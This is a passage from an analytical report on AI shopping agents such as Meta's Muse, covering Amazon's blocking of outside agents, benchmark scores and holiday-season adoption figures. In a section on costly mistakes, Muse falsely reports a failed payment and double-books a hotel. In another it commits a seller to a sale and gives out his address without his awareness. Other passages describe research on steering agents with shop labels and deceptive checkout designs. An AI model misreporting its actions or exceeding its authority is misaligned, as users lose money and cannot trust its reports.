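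Besides raising security and privacy objections, Amazon can argue that it built the warehouses, pays for returns and should have some say over how others use its store. A customer might reply that they never agreed to look at ads in return for buying shoes. Both positions are reasonable, which is partly why the companies will probably settle the matter by bargaining over money and data.

### Why Shopify, Walmart and Best Buy let Muse in

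Herrera gives no commercial terms for Muse's partnerships with these three companies, so it is unclear whether any of them pays Meta for orders or receives anything from it. Still, how each company earns money explains much of its choice.

Shopify has the least to lose. It charges merchants subscriptions for its software and earns fees on payments and other services. It can earn the same payment fee whether Muse or a person makes the purchase, and it has no large store of its own with sponsored listings to protect. It also protects its payment income by keeping the final step of the purchase in its own checkout. Merchants risk more. A small shoe shop gains a customer it might never have reached, but loses the chance to show that customer the rest of its range.

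Walmart is more like Amazon because it also sells ads in its store, but advertising is a much smaller part of its business. Ads brought in about $4.4 billion in the year to January 2025, less than 1% of Walmart's revenue, although they make up a larger share of its profit. At Amazon, advertising was 9.7% of net sales in the third quarter of 2026, according to Rijo, even though net sales include its huge cloud business.

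Walmart also sells less online than Amazon, so it has more to gain from an agent that looks beyond the shop a person normally uses. It now has a chance to win every order that Muse would have placed at Amazon, and may accept losing some advertising in return for new customers. An agent would bring Amazon fewer new customers and put more of its advertising at risk, because so many people already start their shopping there.

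Walmart also still decides which products an agent can choose from, so it could later sell places in that selection, though shoppers might not accept that.

Best Buy sells electronics and appliances, many of them costing hundreds of dollars, and people tend to compare these carefully before they buy. That suits Muse, whose average purchase was above $200. Several shops usually sell the same television, so a shop that Muse cannot use may drop out of the comparison. Joining in is a risk for Best Buy, because an agent that finds the lowest price puts pressure on the retailer's margins and may skip the warranty or installation that a salesperson would have offered. But refusing Muse would not stop shoppers from comparing prices, which they have done on their phones for years.

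Walmart's gamble could still fail if most of Muse's orders there come from people who would have used Walmart's website anyway. Those shoppers would see fewer of its ads, and Walmart would gain few extra sales. Its separate agent profiles should help it tell whether this is happening, because they link an agent's purchases to the customer's order history.

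## How well shopping agents perform in tests

Amazon's advertising income gives it a reason to keep outside agents away, but Jassy attributed their low use to the poor experience they offer. Testers can measure much of that experience, such as whether an agent finds the right product, quotes the correct price and delivery date, gets through checkout, saves time, avoids expensive mistakes and resists sellers' tricks. Researchers have concentrated on product search, where a computer can often check the answer. Much of the evidence on Muse's checkout performance and expensive mistakes comes from journalists who used it for a few of their own errands.

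### Finding the right product

An agent told exactly which product to find will usually find it. *ShopGym* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5 on corresponding tasks in three real online shops and in simulated copies of them. GPT-5 succeeded on 72.7% of the tasks in the real shops and 72.4% in the copies, but the results varied a good deal by task.

| Task | Real shops | Simulated copies |
|---|---|---|
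| Find a specified product | 100% | 100% |
| Find a substitute | 88.9% | 93.3% |
| Browse a collection | 80.0% | 77.8% |
| Narrow the choice with filters | 66.7% | 75.8% |
| Complete a task of several steps | 60.4% | 55.6% |
| Look up the returns policy | 44.4% | 66.7% |

The two totals are so close partly because the differences cancel out. GPT-5 did better with filters and returns policies in the copies than in the real shops, but worse on long tasks. A simulated shop can therefore give a good estimate of overall performance but a wrong one for a particular task. In about one in nine failed attempts on the real shops, the agent reached the product page but didn't add the item to the cart.

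Stronger models do better. On long tasks in a separate set of invented shops, GPT-5-mini succeeded 47.9% of the time, Google's Gemini 3 Flash 59% and GPT-5 62.5%. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, more than a year before Jassy spoke, so the best agents of late 2026 probably score higher. The *ShopGym* results are more useful for showing which tasks are hard than for estimating how well Muse does them.

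*RealWorldShop* (2026) tested three systems in conversations with shoppers. When the shopper clearly requested one item, the systems succeeded 65%, 75% and 91% of the time. When the shopper turned down a recommendation and wanted another, the rates fell to 50%, 55% and 78%. The rates were about as low when one request combined several shopping aims. The gap between the best and worst systems was larger than the gap between easy and hard requests. This is a reason to be wary of any verdict on outside agents as a group, including Jassy's.

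*EComAgentBench* (Du, Li and Zhang, 2026) tests agents on 662 shopping tasks that researchers at Shopee, an online shopping company, built from real Amazon products and reviews. The agent has to settle on one product within 100 tool calls, which are steps such as running a search. Some of the shopper's requirements are in the request, some are in a stored profile that the agent has to look up, and some come out only if the agent asks the right question. Many other benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, make shopping easier than it is by giving the agent the whole request at the start.

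Jassy expects Amazon's assistant to win largely because of what it knows about each customer. A simulated shop with no purchase history cannot test that advantage. The Shopee profile is a partial substitute for that history, but it is tidier than a real one, which includes gifts, returns and things bought for other people in the house.

Answers are also hard to score. Researchers often use an AI model as the judge, but *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026) cites studies showing that an answer's length and position sway these judges, and that they sometimes misjudge whether a task succeeded. *ShopGym* also uses an AI judge, so a difference of a few points between two of its scores may mean little.

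Few of these tests cover an outside agent's main advantage, its ability to search many shops. *AgenticShop* (2026) criticises existing benchmarks for limiting agents to product searches and navigation on sites chosen in advance. WebMall, one of the benchmarks it discusses, does require agents to compare products across shops, but it includes only four shops, all simulated. An agent that uses one shop's filters poorly could still save its user money by finding the same product cheaper elsewhere.

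### Prices and delivery dates

In 2025 Jassy complained about wrong prices and delivery estimates. The investment research firm Bernstein came close to testing the complaint about prices when it compared how well ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Amazon's Alexa and Walmart's Sparky identified products, confirmed prices and enabled a purchase. According to a short summary, *Walmart’s Sparky Delivers Transaction-Ready Precision but Lacks Assortment Breadth*, the retailers' own agents gave precise, ready-to-buy results, but only for goods their shops carried. The general-purpose models struggled because they had no product catalogue or live prices.

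Bernstein's result supports Jassy's complaint. The test is a rare direct comparison between Amazon's assistant and outside tools, though it did not include Muse. None of the five agents tested could complete a purchase unsupervised. This limitation is less serious than it sounds, because many shoppers want to approve purchases themselves, and Muse requires them to.

Muse should get prices right more often than a chatbot working from an old copy of a page, because it opens the shop's live site. Delivery dates are harder to get right, since they depend on the customer's address, the stock in nearby warehouses and sometimes a membership such as Prime. An agent that reads the page without signing in may quote a date that is wrong for that customer. A tester could easily measure accuracy by asking an agent for the price and delivery date of a hundred products, comparing the answers with the final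 checkout page, and then checking when the parcels arrive. The journalists who have reviewed Muse were more interested in whether it could place an order.

### Getting through checkout

In the week of Muse's launch, PYMNTS's *Meta’s Muse Can’t Order a Pizza Without Help* reported that Muse completed none of three test errands: a pizza order from Domino's, a restaurant reservation through the booking service Resy, and a repeat purchase of toilet paper (six rolls) from Amazon. Amazon had not yet blocked Muse, so the block does not explain the failed order there.

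PYMNTS blamed the setup more than the AI's reasoning. Muse needed the tester's Amazon login to see past orders, and Gmail and the calendar each needed a separate connection. Muse then used Stripe's Link wallet for payment, but no transaction completed. Reordering the toilet paper directly on Amazon took the tester less than 30 seconds.

Three failures in a row are discouraging, but they are weak evidence of how often Muse fails. An agent that succeeded on half of such errands would fail all three in one test out of eight. The errands also shared one new account and one payment system, so a single fault could have caused more than one failure.

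Other early reviewers had an easier time. Bell (2026), in *How to get started with Meta's new AI agent, Muse*, found "very little learning curve" after a few days of testing. *Meta’s Muse AI works and creeps me out*, AInauten's summary of a review in The Verge, says that shopping, email and trip planning mostly worked. These reports are compatible with the one from PYMNTS, because starting a conversation with Muse may be easy even if it is hard to connect a shop account and pay.

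PYMNTS's *Why AI Shopping Is Still Just a Smarter Search Bar* described a similar problem before Muse existed. It found that AI tools were very good at research and at drawing up a shortlist, but poor at completing the purchase. It called this "a marketplace failure", because the models were capable enough but the systems for buying across shops did not exist. Muse was partly an attempt to supply those systems, and the pizza test suggests that it had not fully succeeded in its first week.

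Shops cause some of the failures. Yildirim (2026), in *Online Shopping Platforms Turn Against Third-Party AI Agents*, reports that the department store Kohl's and Tapestry, which owns Coach and Kate Spade, don't let agents complete purchases, while Chewy and Neiman Marcus block some agents. Many users have also said that Muse could not shop for them at Adidas. Other blocks are accidental. According to ClawBeat's *The next hurdle for AI agents* (2026), an AI-written summary of a TechCrunch report, checks meant to keep out bots have stopped agents even at Walmart, a Muse partner. Meta, Walmart, Stripe and others have begun work on a common standard for agents dealing with businesses. It might prevent accidental blocks, but shops could still choose to refuse agents.

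Users of xAI's Grok and OpenAI's Dots have also reported trouble at Amazon and elsewhere, according to a Verge article quoted in Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026). Some said their agent no longer worked on sites where it had worked before, including Cars.com and Amtrak. Their experience got worse over the autumn, although the agents themselves may have been improving.

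Tests on live websites are hard to interpret. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) notes that later studies on live sites found agents completing far fewer tasks than earlier results had suggested, and that when a task fails there, the agent's limits are hard to separate from the site's restrictions and missing information. The paper proposes keeping the task and method fixed and varying the merchant. If the same agent can buy shoes at one shop but not at another, the second shop's website is probably at fault. This distinction matters a great deal to Jassy's argument, because he says agents must improve on the poor experience before Amazon lets them in.

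Muse can also cause problems for shops when it does what its user asks. Mia Sato, a reporter for The Verge, asked it to put ten new listings from the secondhand luxury shop The RealReal into a cart, where each item stays reserved for 20 minutes. According to EconoTimes' *Meta’s Muse Repeatedly Put The RealReal Listings Back in a Cart* (2026), Sato repeated the request whenever the holds ran out, which kept the items from other shoppers for hours. Sato never meant to buy them. Yildirim reports that The RealReal responded by making it harder for agents to log in, fill carts and check out. Benchmarks score the result for the agent's user, so they would count this as a success. But the shop also has to consider its other customers, which gave it a reason unrelated to advertising to restrict agents.

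### Mistakes that cost money

A wrong order can be expensive, while a failed one only wastes a few minutes. The Information's *Meta's Muse Agent Almost Cost Me $414* describes the most serious case in the early reviews, a hotel booking. The details here come from Le Fil IA's *L'agent Muse de Meta a failli me coûter 414 dollars* (2026), a French summary that AI agents wrote and no person checked before publication.

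The journalist asked Muse to book two nights at a Marriott in Santa Monica. Muse reported that the payment had failed and the card had not been charged, but the card had been charged. When the journalist shared a screenshot of the charge, Muse provided a confirmation number. It had booked the stay twice, and hotel staff had to cancel one booking to spare the journalist a second bill of about $400.

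The false report is more worrying than an ordinary failure, because people who are told a payment has failed tend to try again and could pay twice. Muse's approval step should stop purchases the user never wanted, but it can't protect someone who approves a purchase and is then misinformed about the result.

An agent can also commit its user to things that purchase approval doesn't cover. Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, reports that Matt Robb used Muse to sell something on Facebook Marketplace. Muse negotiated with a buyer, agreed a price, gave out Robb's address and arranged a pickup without Robb realising that anyone was coming. Meta was investigating, and it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or Robb had already allowed these actions. Robb was selling, so this is only indirect evidence about Muse as a shopper, but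 an agent that bargains for a buyer could make similar commitments.

Neither case shows how often Muse makes serious mistakes. If 2.5 million people had each bought one thing through Muse, a serious mistake in one purchase out of 10,000 would have produced 250 cases like Robb's. His reached the press because it went wrong, so a story like it would be expected even if Muse were very reliable. The hotel booking is stronger evidence, because the journalist set out to test Muse without knowing how it would go, and only a few reporters were doing so that week. They would have been unlikely to hit a one-in-10,000 fault, so serious payment errors were probably a good deal more common than that at launch, though Meta may have fixed the cause since.

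### How sellers and shops can steer an agent

An agent can find a suitable product and still choose badly because of how the shop presents the options. Allouah and colleagues tested this in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) by sending agents to a mock shop page showing two rows of four products. They varied each product's position, price, rating and labels, and recorded what the agents chose, so that they could estimate the effect of each feature separately.

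In estimates from August 2025, agents were nearly seven times as likely to choose a product with "Overall Pick", Amazon's recommendation label, as an otherwise identical one without it. In a second set of estimates, from September, they were nearly nine times as likely. A place in the top row made agents about 1.4 times as likely to choose a product in August and 1.9 times in September. A "Sponsored" label made them about a fifth less likely to choose a product.

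By the September estimates, the agent would have found a $200 product marked "Overall Pick" as attractive as the same product at $66 without the label. The $66 figure is a large extrapolation and should not be taken literally, but an agent that gives a shop's recommendation anything close to that much weight is not spending its user's money well.

Instructions reduced the agents' biases but did not remove them. Agents told to ignore position still favoured the top row by a factor of about 1.5. When the experimenters also told them to put price first, the "Overall Pick" label was worth only about $8 on a $200 product, but the agents gave much less weight to quality. An extra tenth of a star in the customer rating then raised a product's chances of being chosen by 16%, compared with 78% under the ordinary instructions. If a Muse user writes "find me the cheapest", the agent may be less influenced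 by the shop's labels but choose a worse product.

These results suggest that if Amazon let agents in, a seller who pays for a sponsored listing might do slightly worse with them than if it had no ad. Amazon, which decides what to label as its pick, could use that label to steer agents without charging anyone for a click.

Agents that deal with other agents have shown a different weakness. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Microsoft researchers simulated a market in which AI agents represented both customers and businesses, such as Mexican restaurants and building contractors. The customers' agents tended to accept the first proposal they received, so a business in such a market does better by replying quickly than by making a better offer. Some of the customers' agents could also be manipulated. The experiment involved no people, however, and a Muse user who reads a list of options before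 approving one may notice that a later offer is better.

Newer models may be harder to sway, but the label and the top row mattered more in the September estimates than in the August ones. Researchers have also begun to study shop designs that are meant to deceive, such as a pre-ticked box that adds a warranty to the order. *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces* (2026) gives agents 45 purchases to carry through to checkout. One asks for exactly three of a product, and another for the cheapest item in a category of phone cases. Such precise requests make it easy to see whether a trick changed what the agent bought.

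People fall for such tricks too, so an agent should be compared with the person it replaces. *Get In, Decide, Prove* cites research which found that manipulative designs steer agents more readily than they steer people. Muse's approval card should help users catch an unwanted warranty, because they see the total before paying. It helps much less when the agent has picked the wrong product for a bad reason, because the card doesn't show the products the agent passed over.

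### Reordering toilet paper and choosing a $200 product

Jassy also said that outside agents are no more convenient than going to a retailer directly. Whether that is true depends on how long the job takes by hand, *m*. Suppose the agent has a chance *p* of finishing the job, and the user spends time *a* writing the request, reading the results and approving the order. If the user has to do the job by hand whenever the agent fails, the user's average time with an agent is *a* + (1 − *p*) × *m*. The agent saves time only if *a* is less than *p* × *m*.

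Here is the calculation for the toilet paper from the PYMNTS test and for an air purifier costing about $200, bought by someone who has never owned one. The hour for the purifier is an assumption. The 60% is close to GPT-5's score on multi-step tasks in real shops, and the 100% for toilet paper is deliberately set in the agent's favor.

| | Toilet paper, same as last time | Air purifier, unfamiliar |
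|---|---|---|
| Time by hand (*m*) | 30 seconds | 60 minutes |
| Chance that the agent finishes (*p*) | 100% | 60% |
| Most attention the agent can take and still save time (*p* × *m*) | 30 seconds | 36 minutes |

Even a perfect agent could hardly save time on the toilet paper order, because writing the request and approving the order take about as long as ordering directly, even without counting the time to connect the account. Better models won't help much, but reordering the paper automatically when it runs low would, because it removes the request. Amazon says its own assistant can already automate "routine purchases".

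With the purifier, the agent could fail on two tasks out of three and still save time, provided each attempt took less than 20 minutes of the user's attention. The formula also understates the agent's usefulness by treating a failed attempt as worthless. If Muse finds the right purifier but gets stuck at checkout, the user can buy it by hand in a few minutes. However, the formula leaves out bad purchases. If one in ten led to a return that took 45 minutes, returns would add an average of four and a half minutes per purchase, which is acceptable for the purifier but would wipe out the time saved on toilet paper.

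In *I tried Meta Muse for a week*, Radochia (2026) describes asking Muse to search eBay twice a day for vintage electronics such as Palm organisers and Apple PowerBooks. The first list was poor, with items in bad condition or not quite what Radochia wanted. Radochia then asked for only new or excellent items that were available to buy immediately, and "it worked perfectly". The search had previously taken Radochia 30 minutes a night, so Muse saved more time within days than it took to correct. Radochia benefited only from the searching and was still unsure about letting an AI make purchases. This is one collector's account of a hobby, and someone shopping once for a purifier would not save as much time by correcting Muse.

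Shoppers who don't know a product well may need help working out what they want before they choose. Digital Today describes a TechRadar test in which ChatGPT responded to a request for a laptop under $800 with questions about screen size, battery life, portability and whether the buyer needed a touch screen, then produced a buying guide a few minutes later. One-click ordering doesn't offer this help because it starts after the shopper has decided what to buy.

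Amazon can offer purifier buyers advice through Alexa for Shopping as well as one-click ordering, so the assistant is the more relevant comparison with Muse. Alexa for Shopping can draw on Amazon's range and the customer's past orders, but it may miss a better price at Best Buy. Muse can search many other shops but not Amazon, so it will miss any better price there. Someone who wants to be sure of the lowest price currently has to use both, which uses up some of the time that either would save.

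## How many people shop through outside agents

Jassy said that few customers were doing much shopping through outside agents. The best check on that so far is the Thanksgiving weekend of 2026, the first since Muse's release. *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026) reports that more than half of Black Friday shoppers used AI to choose what to buy, but AI agents placed about one in 6,150 orders.

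Both figures can be right, because people use AI for shopping in at least four ways. Someone who wants running shoes can ask a chatbot for advice, click its link to a shop, pay without leaving the chat, or have an agent complete the order on the shop's own pages. Reports often call all four "AI shopping", but Jassy was talking about agents that buy. Far fewer people let an agent buy for them than ask a chatbot for advice.

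### Asking a chatbot about products

People ask ChatGPT around 50 million shopping questions a day, according to an estimate by OpenAI's economists cited in Modern Retail's *Amazon quietly blocks more of OpenAI’s ChatGPT web crawlers* (2025). These include questions such as "how much are running shoes", which a person may ask without planning to buy anything. The estimate is a year old, so the number is probably higher now.

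Salesforce, which sells shopping agents to retailers, uses a much broader measure. It forecast that AI and agents would influence $75.8 billion of online sales worldwide in the week to 30 November, or 21% of the total, according to TMTPost's *赛富时预计2026年网络星期全球线上销售额达3570亿美元* (2026). This could include a shopper who sees an AI recommendation and then buys the shoes without an agent, even if the recommendation made no difference. After that week, The Agile Brand Guide's *The First Agentic Holiday Season* (2026) reported that one in five shoppers had started with AI. That measure is clearer, but it doesn't show whether shoppers or agents placed the orders.

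### Clicking from a chatbot to a shop

Adobe sells marketing and analytics software and can observe visits to a large number of US retail sites. Its *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that clicks from AI services to these sites on Cyber Monday, the Monday after Thanksgiving, were up 91% from a year earlier and 1,373% from two years earlier. The two figures imply growth of about 670% in the first of those two years, so growth has slowed sharply, as it usually does when the base gets larger.

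These visitors are also more likely to buy. The table combines Adobe's Cyber Monday figures with its September figures, which come from *AI traffic drives higher sales for US retail sites* (Sugue, 2026). Revenue per visit is the conversion rate multiplied by the average order value, so the last row calculates the difference in order size by dividing the advantage in revenue per visit by the advantage in conversion rate.

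| Visits from AI compared with other visits | Cyber Monday 2025 | September 2026 | Cyber Monday 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversion rate | 17% higher | 90% higher | 72% higher |
| Revenue per visit | 35% higher | 83% higher | 103% higher |
| Implied average order | 15% larger | 4% smaller | 18% larger |

The conversion advantage was smaller on Cyber Monday than in September, perhaps because nearly everyone who visits a shop that day intends to buy. It has still grown a lot in a year. Some of it is surely a selection effect, since a person who clicks on a chatbot's link has often finished comparing products and chosen one. Heavy users of AI also plan to spend more. PYMNTS's *Black Friday's Biggest Spenders Let AI Lead the Way* (2026) found that people who used AI for all or most of their Black Friday purchases expected to spend 46% more than average.

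Adobe reports growth in AI traffic but not its share of all traffic. In November, the consulting firm Bain found that AI assistants accounted for less than 1% of retailers' traffic, using data from the web analytics company Similarweb (Wahba, 2026, *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*).

The two sources give a rough ceiling on sales. If 1% of visits came from AI and each brought in about twice as much revenue as other visits, those visits produced about 2% of revenue, or a little over $300 million of the $15.6 billion that Americans spent online on Cyber Monday. Adobe and Similarweb cover different sets of shops, so this is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. It also leaves out people who took a chatbot's advice and then opened the shop's app themselves. The people who clicked on these links mostly placed their own orders, so hardly any of the $300 million would count as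 shopping through an outside agent in Jassy's sense.

### Paying inside a chatbot

Purchases inside chatbots have had less time to grow. By November 2025 OpenAI had arranged for ChatGPT users to buy from Walmart, Etsy and Shopify merchants through Instant Checkout, though it later shifted its effort elsewhere. OpenAI's figure of 50 million daily questions doesn't measure how many purchases followed. Walmart has said that people who use its own assistant, Sparky, spend 35% more per order than its average customer, but that figure doesn't count purchases inside ChatGPT either.

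Target also lets ChatGPT users buy its products in a single checkout. Its chief executive, Michael Fiddelke, told analysts in November that agentic shopping still accounted for only a small amount of sales, Wahba reports. Fiddelke had no obvious reason to understate its share, since Target has invested in agentic shopping and wants to be "at the forefront" of it.

The most useful breakdown comes from Forter, which screens online orders for fraud and so has to work out who or what placed them. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) counts only orders that an AI placed and separates them by how the AI paid. Some agents use a shared protocol, such as Google's Universal Commerce Protocol, and their orders are the closest available measure of paying inside a chatbot. Others, including Muse, use the shop's ordinary web pages.

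Among the AI-placed orders that Forter saw, the share that went through a protocol fell from 85% in the week of 7 September, just as Meta was releasing Muse, to 20% in the week of 23 November. ChatGPT placed nearly all of the protocol orders in that November week, and Google placed the rest. The share fell because orders from agents that use web pages grew much faster. The total number of AI-placed orders Forter saw rose sixteenfold between the first week of September and the end of November. If the protocols' share in the first week of September was also 85%, protocol orders grew about fourfold over that period and web-page orders about 85-fold.

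Retailers and AI companies spent much of the year building special connections for agents, but most of the growth in agent shopping came through shops' ordinary websites. This weakens the idea that people will use outside agents only after shops have built such connections. It also means most of the growth depends on access that a shop can withdraw, as Amazon did.

### Orders that agents place

The payments company Stripe recorded $20 million in orders from AI agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday. It processed $40 billion in total payments over the same days a year earlier. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) takes both figures from The New York Times. On that basis, agents accounted for about 0.05% of payments, or slightly less if Stripe's total grew in 2026.

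*美国黑五消费* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, estimates that agents account for a much higher share, 0.4% of online transactions and 0.2% of their value.

| Source | Agents' share of orders | Agents' share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| Huxiu | 0.4%, or 1 in 250 | 0.2% |
| Landymore, from Stripe's figures | Not given | About 0.05% |
| Manic | 0.016%, or 1 in 6,150 | Not given |

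The Huxiu article's summary seems to attribute the 0.4% to Forter, but its text attributes the number only to "another set of data". The article's figures are also hard to reconcile with Forter's. In the 2026 peak season, Forter found that agents' orders averaged $218 and direct purchases averaged $98. At those averages, agents' share of spending should be more than twice their share of orders, or about 0.9%, but in the Huxiu figures it is half their share of orders. The Huxiu shares must describe a different set of orders from Forter's, perhaps one with many small purchases.

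Manic's and Stripe's figures agree much more closely. One order in 6,150, at 2.2 times the usual size, comes to about 0.036% of spending, which is close to Stripe's 0.05%. The agreement is weaker evidence if Manic's estimate rests partly on Stripe's data. Still, the lower estimates look more plausible than 0.4%, and even 0.4% would ordinarily count as few.

Stripe probably sees a large part of agents' orders, though not all of them. Yang, in *Stripe’s AI Shopping Lead Puts Card Giants on Edge*, describes it as the leading company in agent payments. Its Link wallet served about 200 agents by mid-October, including Muse, Grok and a smaller rival called Instinct, according to Konrad (2026), in *Data*. OpenAI and Anthropic did not yet use Link for agents' purchases. In Forter's data for the week to 29 November, Muse placed 53% of agents' orders, Grok 19% and Instinct 6%, so these three agents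 served by Link placed more than three-quarters of the total.

Muse can also pay in other ways, such as Shop Pay, and Stripe may have missed those orders. But Jassy's "few" would still be accurate even if Stripe recorded only a tenth of what agents spent. The total would then be $200 million, or about 0.5% of the $41.5 billion that Adobe says Americans spent online from Black Friday to Cyber Monday.

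### What the weekend implies about Muse

Meta has not published how much people spend through Muse, but Stripe's total also allows a rough estimate. If Muse accounted for about half of the $20 million, its users spent roughly $10 million in four days, or a little over $100 million in six weeks at that pace. The earlier middle estimate for Muse's first six weeks was $500 million, which assumed that everyone who had used it to shop made one $200 purchase.

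The total for those six weeks was probably below $100 million, unless Stripe misses most of Muse's sales. Thanksgiving weekend is the busiest time of the year, and agents were placing far fewer orders in September and October. The low estimate of $50 million, in which one shopper in ten buys anything, therefore looks closer. Many people Meta counts as shopping with Muse were presumably comparing products and then ordering them themselves, or not buying at all.

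Forter's figures support Meta's statement that the average purchase was above $200. Forter found that orders averaged $229 through Muse and $237 through all agents in the 90 days to 29 November. But 72% of agents' orders were below $200 and 4% above $1,000, so a few expensive orders raised the average. Travel orders averaged $509 and food deliveries $119.

### Why the growth rates look so large

Forter reports that agents placed 197 times as many orders over the 2026 Thanksgiving weekend as in the 2025 peak season. Muse, Dots and Claude Duet did not exist in 2025, so almost any use would have produced a huge multiple. A shop that took two orders from agents in 2025 and 394 in 2026 would match Forter's growth rate, even if people placed a million orders there in 2026.

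Better detection can add to the measured growth. Forter first detected Muse in the week of 21 September, about two weeks after its release. Forter presumably counted any orders Muse placed before then as human purchases.

Companies also count different things under the same name. *Shopify Says AI Shopping Agents Are Selling 3.3x More* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that Shopify's sales through AI agents were 3.3 times their level on the previous Black Friday. That is hard to reconcile with Forter's figure of 197 unless Shopify includes sales that began in a chatbot and ended with a person paying, which were already common in 2025. Shopify gave no dollar figure. *AI shopping traffic quadruples in commercetools Black Week* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that commercetools, which sells software for online shops, said traffic from shopping agents quadrupled in a month. An agent may open dozens of pages to compare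 prices and then buy nothing, so traffic can grow much faster than orders.

Nearly all of these companies gain if retailers believe that shopping agents will become common. Adobe and Salesforce sell retailers AI tools, Forter offers to tell good agents from fraudulent ones, and Shopify wants merchants to sell through its catalog. Their counts may still be right, but this interest may explain why they publish many growth rates and few shares of the total. Stripe earns money when agents pay, so its disappointing figure of $20 million is more convincing.

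Stripe's head of economic research, Ernie Tedeschi, called agents "a pretty small slice of the business" and said that people who use them "seem to be coming back." Repeat use would count against Jassy's explanation that a poor experience is keeping people from using agents. But Tedeschi gave no repeat rate, and people who keep using a new product are usually the ones it suits.

### What shoppers tell surveys

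Surveys suggest much wider use of outside shopping agents than the order data does. The table includes four new sources: Bisaha's *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping* (2026), EMARKETER's *Cyber Week will show how well retailers have adopted AI* (2026), Dynamic Business's *Retailers using AI agents are seeing bigger baskets this Cyber Week*, and PYMNTS's *Shoppers Would Send AI Agents to Marketplaces Over Brand Sites* (2026).

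| Source | People asked | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMARKETER, from a survey by Impact | US consumers | Plan to use AI while shopping this holiday season | 69% |
| Bisaha, from the National Retail Federation | US shoppers | Plan to use AI for holiday shopping this weekend | 59% |
| Wahba | Adults | Have used AI for at least one shopping task | 54% |
| PYMNTS | Consumers | Would send an agent to a marketplace, even at identical prices | 40% |
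| Dynamic Business, from a survey by Salesforce | 501 Australian consumers | Have tried a personal AI agent | 37% |
| Wahba | Adults | Trust generative AI to handle transactions for them | 23% |

The answers depend heavily on the wording and on who was asked. The share who planned to use AI on one particular weekend in one survey was larger than the share who had ever used it for shopping in another. Part of the reason may be that the first survey covered "shoppers", which leaves out adults who weren't going to buy anything. People may also count uses of AI that Jassy would not. The most popular planned uses in Impact's survey were finding deals, comparing prices and summarising promotions, all of which a chatbot can do.

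The Australian result is probably the easiest to misread. Meta had not released Muse there, and many respondents probably had an ordinary chatbot in mind, so the survey doesn't show that 37% of consumers had tried an agent like Muse. If they had, Jassy would be badly wrong, at least about Australia. The same survey found that 78% trusted the recommendations they got from AI, but that is very different from trusting AI to make purchases.

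None of these questions measures how many people have let an agent place an order, but the order data allow a rough estimate. At $218 each, Stripe's $20 million comes to about 92,000 orders. If 23% of the roughly 270 million adults in the United States trust AI to handle a transaction, that is about 62 million people, or roughly 670 for each order. Even if Stripe's figure covers only a tenth of the orders agents placed that weekend, the busiest shopping weekend of the year, there were still about 67 such people for each order.

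### Why willingness runs ahead of behaviour

People can trust AI with a transaction and still prefer to make it themselves. Answering a survey is also easier than making a first purchase through Muse, which means setting up the app, connecting a payment method and risking a wrong order. And someone who says yes is probably imagining an agent that works at the shops they use.

Visa, which wants AI agents to pay with its cards, tested 22 agents by having them shop for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance. Wahba reports that only 57% of the attempts led to a suitable purchase or suggestion. Many agents misinterpreted what the shopper wanted or failed to ask the right questions. This fits Jassy's explanation that people hold back from using agents because the experience is poor.

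The Huxiu article offers a different explanation: shops have already made paying very easy. It says shoppers spend most of their time deciding what to buy, and AI can help with that and leave the payment to them. Ryan McInerney, Visa's chief executive, similarly said in September that people were adopting AI for shopping before they used it to pay, according to PYMNTS's *Visa CEO Says AI Shopping Has Arrived but Agentic Payments Haven’t* (2026). Some people also enjoy shopping, which Bryan MacDonald, a marketing director quoted by Landymore, called "not really a problem to be solved."

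If few people shop through agents only because the agents are too clumsy, use should rise quickly as they improve, and Amazon's position will become harder to maintain. If the reason is that people don't mind clicking "buy" themselves, even an excellent agent may place few orders, though it could still decide which shop people buy from. The number of orders agents place would then be a poor measure of how much outside AI matters to Amazon.

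### Low use where agents are blocked

Use of outside agents at Amazon is a poor measure of demand for them because Amazon blocks them. Clicks from chatbots to Amazon are a poor measure for a similar reason. In November 2025 Amazon began using its robots.txt file to exclude ChatGPT's search crawler and the program ChatGPT uses to fetch live pages when someone asks a question. A chatbot that can't read Amazon's current prices will probably send fewer people there.

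This problem affects national figures less. Amazon takes nearly 40% of US online spending, according to Modern Retail. Suppose that shoppers would use agents for the same share of their spending at every store, that every store except Amazon allows agents, and that customers whose agents are blocked buy from Amazon themselves. Agents could then reach only about 60% of the market. On these assumptions, Stripe's 0.05% would rise to about 0.08% if Amazon let agents in, so Amazon's block can't explain why the total is so small.

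The block could have a larger indirect effect. Someone who buys most things from Amazon has little reason to set up an agent that can't shop there, and so never uses one at Best Buy either. The PYMNTS survey suggests this may be common: 40% of consumers would send an agent to a marketplace, a site where many sellers trade, even if a brand's own site offered the same price and shipping. Amazon is the country's largest marketplace. Other shops block agents too. On the other hand, if Muse could shop at Amazon, some of the orders it now places at Walmart would move to Amazon without adding to the total.

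Amazon has better evidence, because it could count how many customers sent Muse to the store in the 12 days before the block and how many of those visits ended in a purchase. Since then, each popup about an unauthorized agent has meant that a customer tried to use one. A steady or rising number of popups would be direct evidence of demand, although some would come from an agent retrying the same page.

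The most helpful comparison for outsiders would be with retailers that allow Muse. Walmart should be able to use its Agent Profiles to work out what share of its online orders Muse places. Remarks from other retailers are less useful. Michael Bender, the chief executive of Kohl's, said in October that agentic commerce was still small there, but Kohl's does not let agents complete purchases, so its low number has the same flaw as Amazon's.

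Even Walmart's share could be misleading. Its customers may differ from Amazon's, and people who like agents may have moved to Walmart because it accepts them. It would be better to follow a fixed group of Walmart customers who had already set up Muse and count how many of their orders they placed through it after three months. If they let Muse place one order in five, Amazon's block is probably hiding a lot of demand. If they tried it once and went back to the Walmart app, Jassy's explanation of why so few people shop this way would look much stronger.

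## How analysts, investors and the press reacted

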